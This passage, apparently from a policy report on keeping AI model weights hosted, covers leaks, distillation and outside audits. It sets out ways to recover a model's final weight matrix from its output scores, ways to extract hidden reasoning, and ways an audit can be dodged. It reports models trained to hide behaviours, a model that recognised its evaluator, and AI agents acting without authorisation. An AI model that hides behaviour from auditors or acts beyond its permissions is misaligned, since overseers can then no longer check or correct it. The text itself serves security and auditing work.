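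At 0.03 bits per token, stealing Large 4 would take about 280 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 years at the rate of the 20-customer test. But a 256-bit encryption key could leak in roughly 8,500 tokens, fewer than many users generate in an afternoon. The researchers therefore warn that their monitor doesn't protect small secrets.

### Whether a cloud company is an insider

Most of this assumes that the developer controls the machines. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so its weights also sit in other companies' data centres. Each of these companies adds another factor to the product in the formula.

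In a November 2025 post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own rules by hosting its models with other companies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies that run its models. A model is at most as secure as the companies that host it, and Habryka thinks that Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which have interests of their own, could get at the weights if they really wanted to.

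Anthropic replied that this threat is outside the policy's scope. A May 2025 update had excluded sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic takes to include cloud company staff with access to the machines. Anthropic also requires its hosting partners to match its own controls, such as audit logs, approval by several people and protection against insiders. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the weights are probably encrypted except inside a locked-down part of the machine, which would make theft difficult even for the building's owner.

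Habryka answered that nobody would expect "insider" to cover the staff and executives of another company. He estimated that the exclusion leaves out hundreds of people with the opportunity and motive to take the weights.

He has the better argument about wording. Anthropic's standard lists "internal employees" among the people it covers, and its footnote on insiders explains that phrase, so a reader would naturally take insiders to be Anthropic's own staff. His claim about the danger is weaker. He doesn't point to any theft or attempted theft by a cloud company, and one that stole from a major customer would risk its whole hosting business if anyone found out. But an employee with access might take that risk even if the company never would.

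The stakes were high because Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company has since rewritten the policy and changed some of those commitments, so the dispute is about an earlier version. But any developer that adopts hosted-only testing on rented servers still has to decide whether its customers' engineers are a bigger risk than the server provider's.

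### Control during and after the test

A developer that runs the model can watch what customers do with it. Anthropic uses separate AI models to check Claude Opus 4's prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of content, which at first covered only biological weapons. Slower and more accurate systems check conversations afterwards. RAND recommends combining evidence from all of a user's sessions, since someone with bad intentions may spread suspicious questions over many of them. It also recommends suspending the account in severe cases.

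A series of small interventions can work because serious misuse usually takes time. The experts Anthropic consulted thought an AI model would contribute to a biological weapon mostly by helping with long projects, over many conversations. The developer therefore gets several chances to notice the project and stop it. Someone with stolen weights could work for months on a private machine without anyone watching.

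Hosting also lets the developer repair its safeguards. People regularly find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. When Anthropic learns of one, it generates many similar prompts, trains its filters to recognise them and aims to deploy the improved filters within days or weeks. A self-hosting customer would have to install the new filters itself.

The developer can relax its safeguards in the same way. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain filters because legitimate scientists sometimes need answers that would be dangerous in other hands. It can switch the filters back on if an organisation misuses the exemption. A developer could offer the bank from the earlier example a similar arrangement for its security tests, and end it when the tests finish.

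All of these controls can fail. Anthropic's testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks despite the filters, and a banned user can return under another name. The filters also block some harmless requests. Even so, the developer has more control than it would over a copy on someone else's machine, where it has no filters, logs or accounts. Anthropic doubts that its safeguards could pass its own tests if it released the weights.

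If a fault is too serious to repair, the developer can withdraw the model, though customers who depend on it would lose access. For example, if the bank discovers in the second week that the model sometimes deletes files, the developer can take it offline for all 20 testers that afternoon.

### The same rule protects revenue

Training a large model costs far more than running it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent for generating a thousand tokens. Someone who already had GPT-4's weights could therefore generate at least 15 trillion tokens for the price of training it. A customer that keeps its test copy gets most of the value of the developer's investment without paying for it, and a competitor that obtains the copy could sell the same service for less.

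Hosted access prevents this and lets the developer charge for every token. It also helps protect the developer's methods, because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. This protection is only partial. Code and documents also contain the techniques, and employees who know them can disclose them in a conversation at a conference, even if the company's servers are secure.

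After a leak, a developer that cares only about public safety and one that cares only about money would both require testing to stay on their own servers, and both could truthfully call this a security measure. An outsider who sees only the requirement can't tell the two developers apart. A developer's own staff may also disagree about the reason for it.

A developer's motive for keeping weights is easier to see when safety and revenue call for different choices. A developer worried mainly about misuse has little reason to withhold a small, old model that does nothing dangerous, but one worried mainly about revenue might still withhold it to avoid competing with itself. Anthropic judged in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below its threshold for dangerous capabilities to need only ordinary protections, but did not publish the model's weights. Concern about the most dangerous misuse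 therefore can't fully explain that decision, although Anthropic may have had lesser harms in mind.

A developer's exceptions to the rule can also reveal its motives. If it lets several cloud companies run their own copies of the model because they bring in customers, but refuses a copy to an unpaid safety researcher with a well-guarded machine, money is probably part of the reason. The developer could answer that cloud companies have better security than researchers, and it might be right. To check, an outsider would need to know how well each guards its machines, but companies rarely publish this, partly because the details would help thieves.

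## What can still be taken through a hosted service

People outside the company can take some of a hosted model's value through its output. A stranger with a customer's key can use the model, and a competitor can train its own model on the answers. In 2024, researchers calculated part of a hosted model's weights from the numbers a service returned with its answers. Most of these losses are smaller than the loss from a weight leak, but refusing to send out copies of the model doesn't prevent them.

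### Borrowed and leaked keys

In April 2026, a private Discord group used a contractor's credentials to get into Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had offered to only about 40 organisations. The group also had to find the model. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed by Landymore in *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI*, they guessed its online location from the way Anthropic had stored earlier models, some details of which had come out in a data breach at another AI company.

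The group kept using the model, reportedly out of curiosity rather than for hacking. A spokesperson quoted in AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) said Anthropic was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems. This wording suggests the company heard about the intrusion from outsiders, although a developer can log every request to a hosted model.

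Elon Musk's company xAI took two months to deal with a similar problem. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on 1 May that an xAI employee had published a private key on GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for such mistakes, had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. Anyone who found it could query at least 60 private or customised models. Some were unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot Grok, and xAI had apparently trained others on data from SpaceX and Tesla. Hours after GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, the code containing the key disappeared from GitHub. Removing the code doesn't disable the key, so xAI also had to cancel it.

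None of these reports describes stolen weights. The Discord group could use Mythos, and anyone with the xAI key could also have tried to extract internal training data from the private models. That second risk matters for customer tests because a bank may ask the developer to train a version on the bank's own code. A leaked key to that version would put both the bank's secrets and the developer's model at risk.

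Hosting the weights also does not restrict what an AI agent does through its tools. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Training a second model on the answers

A competitor can copy some of a hosted model's skills without breaking in, by training its own model on the hosted model's answers. This is called distillation. Suppose a competitor wants the hosted model's skill at finding faults in payment software. It sends tens of thousands of code samples and asks for the fault in each. It then discards the answers whose suggested repairs don't work and trains its own model on the rest. The US think tank CNAS (2026) explains that a distiller can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

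The student learns one token at a time. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

*L* = −∑ₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. For example, if the teacher names line 14 as the faulty one and the student gave "14" only a 10% chance, this token adds 2.3 to *L*. Once the student gives it a 60% chance, the token adds only 0.5. After enough examples, the student will often give the teacher's sort of answer to new code as well. The rival doesn't need the teacher's weights, and the student can have a different size and design.

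Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all consider this a breach of their terms of service.

Anthropic made the most detailed of these accusations on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek used some prompts to have Claude grade answers, and others to have it write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's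 campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The accounts mostly belonged to resellers that offer Claude where Anthropic doesn't. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic already supported limits on chip exports to China and used the accusation to argue for them. That gives it a reason to stress how much the Chinese companies depended on Claude, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

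Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that CNN asked all three companies for comment. None had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

Moonshot did answer a later accusation, that its model Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude. On 21 July its head of business, Huang Zhenxin, denied the rumours and said K3's performance came from three techniques the company had developed itself (UDN, *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*). The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, claimed to have information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model for K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Researchers quickly objected that nobody had shown any evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

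A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce also called the US claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives some support to the claim that American developers use it too. It calls distillation from closed models a long-standing grey area, and notes that xAI has distilled from OpenAI and that the US institute Ai2 builds its Olmo models partly on the output of closed ones. But showing that distillation is common does little to answer the charge of using thousands of fake accounts.

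Moonshot's denial doesn't settle the February accusation either. Moonshot could have collected millions of Claude's answers, and most of K3's improvement could still have come from its own techniques. The White House's claim about Fable has less public evidence behind it than Anthropic's claims about its older models. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of more than 23 million further exchanges between May and July. But the only attempt to distil Fable it describes was by another company, Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards.

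The September accusations describe distillation on a much larger scale. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second group. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had collected them through apps and services that forward requests to Claude. A developer that watches only for suspicious accounts would miss this, because the conversations came from genuine users.

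Distillation is harder to hide in a private test. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which aren't open to the general public. But a single dishonest tester could still collect enough exchanges to be useful. In the earlier example, each of 20 customers received 10 million tokens a day. Over three weeks, one customer would receive 210 million tokens, or 105,000 exchanges at an assumed 2,000 tokens each. This is about two-thirds of the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. A daily quota of 1 million tokens would reduce the total to about 10,500 exchanges, but it would also make the test less thorough.

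### Hidden reasoning and the limits of a distilled copy

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually show customers only a summary of this reasoning, partly because the full text, with its false starts and corrections, makes better training material than the answer alone.

Distillers have therefore sent requests meant to extract the hidden text. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI found 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on two days in July 2026. ANI's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI eventually traced related activity to more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that everyone involved was working together.

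On 23 October OpenAI fixed a separate flaw in its API that had let the security firm Xint recover hidden reasoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Xint argued that the flaw could have allowed large-scale distillation, but didn't report training a model on what it recovered.

OpenAI has since strengthened its defences. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra's new ones. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and real attackers may use methods that the automated attacks did not.

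How much a student model gains from seeing a teacher model's hidden reasoning is less certain. OpenAI trained two copies of one student on a teacher's programming and defensive security work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what a customer normally sees. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the copy that saw the reasoning usually did better on security tests after the initial training. After further training, it led only at the highest level of computing power tested and fell behind at lower levels. Others may therefore be able to copy much of a model's skill from its ordinary answers, even if the developer hides its reasoning perfectly.

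A developer can also make the visible text less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to do this by changing how the teacher model chooses its tokens. On two sets of mathematics problems, student models learned significantly less from the altered answers than from ordinary ones when the teacher's accuracy was the same. But a customer's test may also depend on style or explanation, which accuracy on mathematics problems doesn't measure.

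Even a good student learns mainly the skills the distiller asked about, and it may do badly on rare cases the collected answers didn't cover. The distiller also doesn't get the teacher's weights or internal calculations. It has to supply its own starting model, and a weak one limits the result.

A more worrying difference is that distillers can copy a model's capabilities without its protections, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026). The developer's filters stay on its servers, and a distiller can leave the teacher's refusals out of the training data. Stolen weights would also arrive without the filters, but they would at first keep the refusals that the developer had trained into the model. Anthropic says its own research shows that distillation can increase a model's dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain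 little about those subjects, because the student's general reasoning improves.

### Calculating part of the weights

A customer can sometimes recover actual weights if the service returns scores as well as text. Just before a model chooses a token, it has summarised the conversation so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list, *h*, is the model's hidden width. The final layer multiplies the hidden state *g* by a matrix of weights *W* to give one score for every token in the vocabulary:

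*s* = *Wg*.

If the vocabulary has *V* tokens, *W* has *V* rows and *h* columns. *V* may be 100,000 while *h* is only a few thousand, so at most *h* of the *V* scores can vary independently.

A tiny model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2 shows how this gives the width away. Suppose the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The model then gives these scores for three prompts:

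| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

The customer sees only the four scores for each prompt. But the third row of scores is twice the first minus the second, and the row from any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two. The number of independent rows in the table, called its rank, is therefore 2, which equals the hidden width. If the hidden width had been 3, the third row would normally not have been a combination of the first two.

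The customer can measure a real model's hidden width, *h*, by sending more prompts than the largest plausible value of *h* and counting the independent rows in the resulting matrix of scores. Rounding makes every row look slightly independent, so the customer calculates the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. The first *h* values are large, and the rest are close to zero.

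The same scores reveal most of what there is to know about *W*, except for one ambiguity. For any invertible *h* × *h* matrix *A*,

*Wg* = (*WA*)(*A*⁻¹*g*),

so *WA* with suitably changed hidden states gives exactly the same scores as *W* with the original ones. The customer can find a matrix of the form *WA* but can't tell which *A* separates it from the real one.

Carlini and colleagues did this to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The services showed scores for only a few of the most likely tokens, but let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers raised the scores of a few tokens at a time until those tokens appeared in the list, then subtracted what they had added. They repeated this until they had the full set of scores.

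For under $20, they recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to the ambiguity just described. This showed that their hidden widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and estimated that recovering its whole final matrix would cost less than $2,000.

The final matrix is a small part of a large model. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 8,192, so its final matrix has about 262 million weights, less than 0.4% of the total. Nobody could run the model with only this matrix. But a competitor who learns the hidden width can infer something about the model's size, which developers often keep secret.

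OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them. The defences the researchers proposed included adding random noise to the scores and stopping customers from raising scores and viewing them in the same request. Returning only text removes the easiest method of attack, but it also removes information that auditors could use.

Extraction attacks in 2026 also targeted models' hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware, the August paper *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* recovered this text from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The attack no longer worked after the companies had acknowledged the researchers' report. It recovered no weights, but a competitor training a model would probably gain more from the reasoning than from a final matrix.

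### Comparing these losses with a weight leak

| Loss | What the other party gets | Cost to the other party | Detection | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight leak | The complete model | Little if a recipient hands over the file; then the hardware to run it | Difficult if the holder keeps the copy private | No |
| Access leak | Use of the complete model, and any answers saved | Almost nothing with a working key | Possible from the logs, if somebody checks them | Yes, by cancelling the key, but saved answers remain |
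| Distillation | A different model with some of the same skills | Fees for the answers, plus the cost of training the student | Easier for large campaigns than for small ones or bought transcripts | It can stop further collection but can't withdraw the student |
| Parameter extraction, as done in 2024 | The hidden width and an equivalent of the final matrix | Under $20 for small models, and an estimated $2,000 or less for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Possible, because the attack needs many unusual requests | It can change what the service returns but can't take back what it has revealed |

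Distillation comes closest to a weight leak, because the other party ends up with a working model that the developer can't switch off, but it costs more. If an exchange contains 2,000 tokens and the developer charges $25 per million (both assumed), the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation would cost $800,000, and Alibaba's 151 million about $7.6 million. The second figure is still less than a tenth of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, and distillers who use stolen cards spend less. Distillers also have to pay for training, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* repeats Anthropic's point that large-scale distillation still takes substantial computing power.

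Distillation also gives a developer more time to respond than weight theft does. A thief can start using a stolen model the day the copying finishes, while a distiller has to collect answers, train a student model on them and test it. A developer that notices the collection early can interrupt it before the student performs well. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

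Somebody with a leaked key can save the model's answers and still train a student model on them after the developer cancels the key. A key that stays valid for two months after it becomes public, as xAI's did, could do the developer much more harm than two months of free use. If the developer limits how much output anyone can collect with each key in a day, it also limits what a student model can learn from answers saved before anyone notices the leak.

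## What outside auditors can and cannot check

The limits that slow down distillers also slow down auditors, the outside researchers and government institutes that test AI models for risks. If a developer gives nobody a copy of the weights, auditors have to work with the access they get through its servers. The developer decides how much access to give, from just a chat window to nearly as much as a copy would provide.

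### Five levels of access

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model built to find faults in payment software is overlooking faults in one supplier's code. The auditor could investigate this at five levels of access.

If the service returns only text, the auditor can plant the same 200 faults in code from this supplier and from another, and count how many the model finds in each. This would show whether the model treats the two suppliers differently. It wouldn't rule out other triggers that make the model overlook faults, such as a third supplier or a phrase in a comment, because the auditor can only test triggers they think of.

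Some services also return output scores, which give the probability of each possible next token. When the model answers "no fault", the auditor can see whether it nearly gave the opposite answer (a 45% chance, say) or was not close (0.1%). The scores don't show what lowered the probability, or whether they come from the model alone. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment that used this limit to hide flaws from an auditor. The auditor, itself an AI model, could send any inputs to a medical prediction model and get scores back. The researchers had planted the flaws in hidden software around the model, so a flawed model answered in the same form as a sound one.

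With fine-tuning, the auditor supplies training examples, and the developer's servers adjust a separate copy of the weights. If training on a few dozen faults from the supplier's code makes the model find nearly all the others, it probably had the skill already and wasn't using it. The auditor can't learn from this test why the model missed the faults before. Auditors can also use fine-tuning to check whether a safeguard survives further training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied openly available protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. It reported in October 2026 that this safeguard worked but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

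An auditor with access to a model's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output, can look for information the model has picked up but left out of its answer. The auditor trains a small program called a probe to recognise the pattern that faulty code normally produces in the activations, then looks for that pattern when the model labels the code clean. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to keep the user's gender secret. When asked, it answered that it had no information, but its activations contained strong signals for "female". The researchers picked this example for clarity, so it doesn't show how often the method works. A signal in the activations also doesn't prove that the model used it. To test that, the auditor has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

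With the full weights, the auditor can do all of this in private, try methods the developer never planned for, and repeat the test on the same file years later. But the weights don't show why the developer trained the model as it did. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "outside-the-box" access to mean access to the training data, code, documents and internal test results that might explain this. With one training file, an auditor could answer in minutes a question that months of experiments on the weights would leave open.

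### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues think that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can find failures but can't show that there are none. Nobody can try every possible input, so auditors test the ones they expect to matter. A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no failures. After 10,000 random tests without a failure, the model could plausibly still fail on as many as 300 of every million requests, and that estimate applies only to requests like the ones tested.

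Black-box auditors can't examine the parts of a system separately, so a filter may hide a fault in the model behind it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer. A developer that knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the fault.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. The auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use them to guide the search. Internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no probe can tell from the activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model is unlikely to adjust its answers to that user's politics. This is stronger evidence than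 thousands of ordinary conversations would provide, but it depends on the quality of the probes, since a better one might detect the user's politics.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any kind of model, shows how the system behaves in practice, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues say that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit, but they don't say it is useless, so the two positions are compatible.

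Later experiments had more mixed results. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained it further not to admit the behaviour. A small AI model, the investigator, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each version with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

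| Tool given to the investigator, besides ordinary chat | Needs the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with helper | No | 58.0% |
| Getting the model to write the user's next message, with helper | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with helper | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

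A second AI model acted as a helper, writing many varied prompts and running them all. Without it, the three best tools did no better than ordinary chat. Some white-box tools helped on some models. Among versions that learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference to versions that learned from example conversations.

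This challenges the idea that deeper access automatically gives better audits, but it doesn't show that white-box access is worthless. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence from its tools. A more capable investigator might do better. An auditor with the weights can also use every black-box method.

The three best tools in the experiment need more control than a chat window gives. A service that accepts only ordinary messages doesn't let an auditor submit raw text or write the beginning of the model's answer. The developer could therefore greatly improve an audit by lifting this restriction for the auditor, without sharing the weights.

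Other experiments show a clearer advantage for deeper access. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tested for bias by changing a model's activations, and often found substantial bias where a test of inputs and outputs had found little. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a set of black-box techniques detected a loyalty that researchers had trained into a model only once the auditors knew whom it favoured. A black-box audit may therefore miss a narrow behaviour completely, even though it can detect behaviours that show up in many conversations.

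### Deeper access without a copy

A developer can allow deeper tests without handing over the weights. The auditor writes a program, the developer's server runs it on the model, and the auditor receives the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. It allows every technique on their list that needs gradients, activations or fine-tuning, and stops the auditor only from copying the weights. The auditor can first develop the program on a mock version of the model, which the auditor fully controls, to avoid wasting time on the real one.

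Keeping the file on the server doesn't fully protect it, because the results can give away the weights. The previous section showed how an outsider who sees only a model's scores, *s* = *Wg*, can calculate the final matrix *W* up to an unknown factor. An auditor who also sees the hidden states *g* can remove that uncertainty. In the four-token example, the hidden states (2, 1) and (1, 3) gave token A scores of 2 and 1. If token A's weights are *a* and *b*, then

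2*a* + *b* = 2 and *a* + 3*b* = 1,

so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which are exactly the secret weights. For a real model, the auditor collects *h* independent hidden states as the columns of a matrix *G* and the matching scores as the columns of *S*, and calculates *W* = *SG*⁻¹. The same trick works on any other layer that multiplies by a matrix, if the auditor can see the numbers going in and coming out.

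The developer can prevent this by limiting how many numbers leave the server, since the auditor would need at least as many numbers as the matrix contains. Many audits need far fewer. For the payment-software question, the probe can run on the server and return one verdict per piece of code. But the developer can also use security as an excuse to refuse awkward requests, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes about what auditors may ask for. They also say that designing a service that is secure but flexible enough for a rigorous audit is an unsolved problem.

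Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. The auditors would sign confidentiality agreements, as the developer's employees do. Employees may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

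All of these arrangements follow the hosted-only rule, because no recipient gets a copy of the model. But the auditor has to trust that the developer's server ran the program on the right model.

### Checking that the audited model is the one on sale

A developer can change a hosted model or its safeguards without changing the model's name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request in its test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

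Differences between the model auditors test and the one customers use are often innocent. The developer may have fixed a fault or compressed the model to save money. But it could also be showing auditors a careful, expensive model and selling customers a cheaper one. An auditor who has the model file can check whether it matches another copy by comparing their hashes, which are short codes that change if any part of a file changes. An auditor who can only query a hosted model has to compare its answers instead.

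Suppose the model names line 14 as the faulty one 70% of the time during the audit. The auditor wants to notice if the version on sale does so only 60% of the time. The number of samples needed from each is

*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is 0.7, *p*₂ is 0.6 and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, which statisticians call the test's power. The result is about 356 samples from each model. With only 100, the power falls to 32%, so the auditor would usually miss the switch.

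A question that separates the two models better needs fewer samples. If the version on sale named line 14 only 40% of the time, 42 samples from each would be enough. But a developer can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model:

| Share of requests sent to the cheaper model | How often customers see "line 14" | Samples needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 356 |
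| 50% | 65% | 1,377 |
| 20% | 68% | about 8,400 |
| 10% | 69% | about 33,300 |

An auditor who doesn't know in advance which answers will differ can compare whole texts over many prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a test called maximum mean discrepancy, which checks whether texts from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble texts from the other source. If *k* measures the similarity of two texts, the test estimates

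E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* and *x*′ come from one model, *y* and *y*′ come from the other, and E is the average. The result is zero if both sources produce the same mix of texts. With a simple measure of similarity and an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test's median power was 77.4% against a range of changes to the model. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match Meta's published weights.

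Outside auditors can compare a hosted Llama model's answers with reference answers because anyone can run Llama and produce them. With a closed model, the reference answers also come from the developer's own servers. If the developer serves the same inferior model to the auditor and to customers, the comparison will show no difference.

The auditor also has to use the same settings on both sides of the comparison and account for repeated testing. Twenty separate tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Even a correct alarm shows only that something changed, and the change may have been an improvement.

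Testing the weights directly creates a different problem, because an auditor may end up comparing a model alone with models that run behind filters. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek's models from their weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. This let it attribute the political censorship it found to the models rather than to a filter on DeepSeek's service. But CAISI compared them with models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights aren't public, so it presumably queried those through their developers' services. DeepSeek's models complied with 95 to 100% of harmful requests that used public jailbreaks, compared with 5 to 12% for the US models. Filters on the US developers' services may account for some of that gap.

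### What the developer can see and control during a test

An auditor who queries a hosted model sends the test questions to the developer, which can read them and train the next version on them. The developer can also recognise the auditor from account or payment details, and the model itself may identify who is testing it. AISI ran an AI agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform, and the agent identified the institute by name despite countermeasures.

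Usage limits can also distort the results. The previous section suggested daily quotas to hinder distillers, but long tests need a lot of output. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to break into a simulated company network. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. Under a quota of 10 million tokens a day, one run that long would take more than a week, and the 12 runs that AISI made would take about three months. If the auditor cut each run short to save time, the model would look less capable than it is.

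Contracts can reduce these problems. The terms in the table are suggestions, not an existing standard.

| What the developer can do | Effect on the audit | Term that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Read the questions | It can train the model to pass | No training on them, deletion by a fixed date, and some questions held back for a later test |
| Recognise the auditor | It can serve a better model | Permission to send some of the queries through ordinary customer accounts |
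| Limit use | Long tests fail | A minimum quota based on the planned tests |
| Change the model | Results mix two versions | A fixed version, available until the audit ends |
| End access | Auditors avoid awkward questions | A notice period, and the right to publish the reason |

It would be difficult to ban the developer from ever reading the auditor's questions, because it needs to watch for stolen accounts and misuse. Instead, the developer could scan the questions automatically, let staff read them only after an alert, and give the auditor a record of each time staff did so. But the developer would keep that record itself, so the auditor couldn't be sure it was complete without special hardware that hides the questions from the developer.

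Permission to use ordinary accounts is probably the most valuable term because it makes the other promises easier to check. The auditor can send the same prompts from its official account and from an anonymous one, then use the tests described above to compare the answers.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

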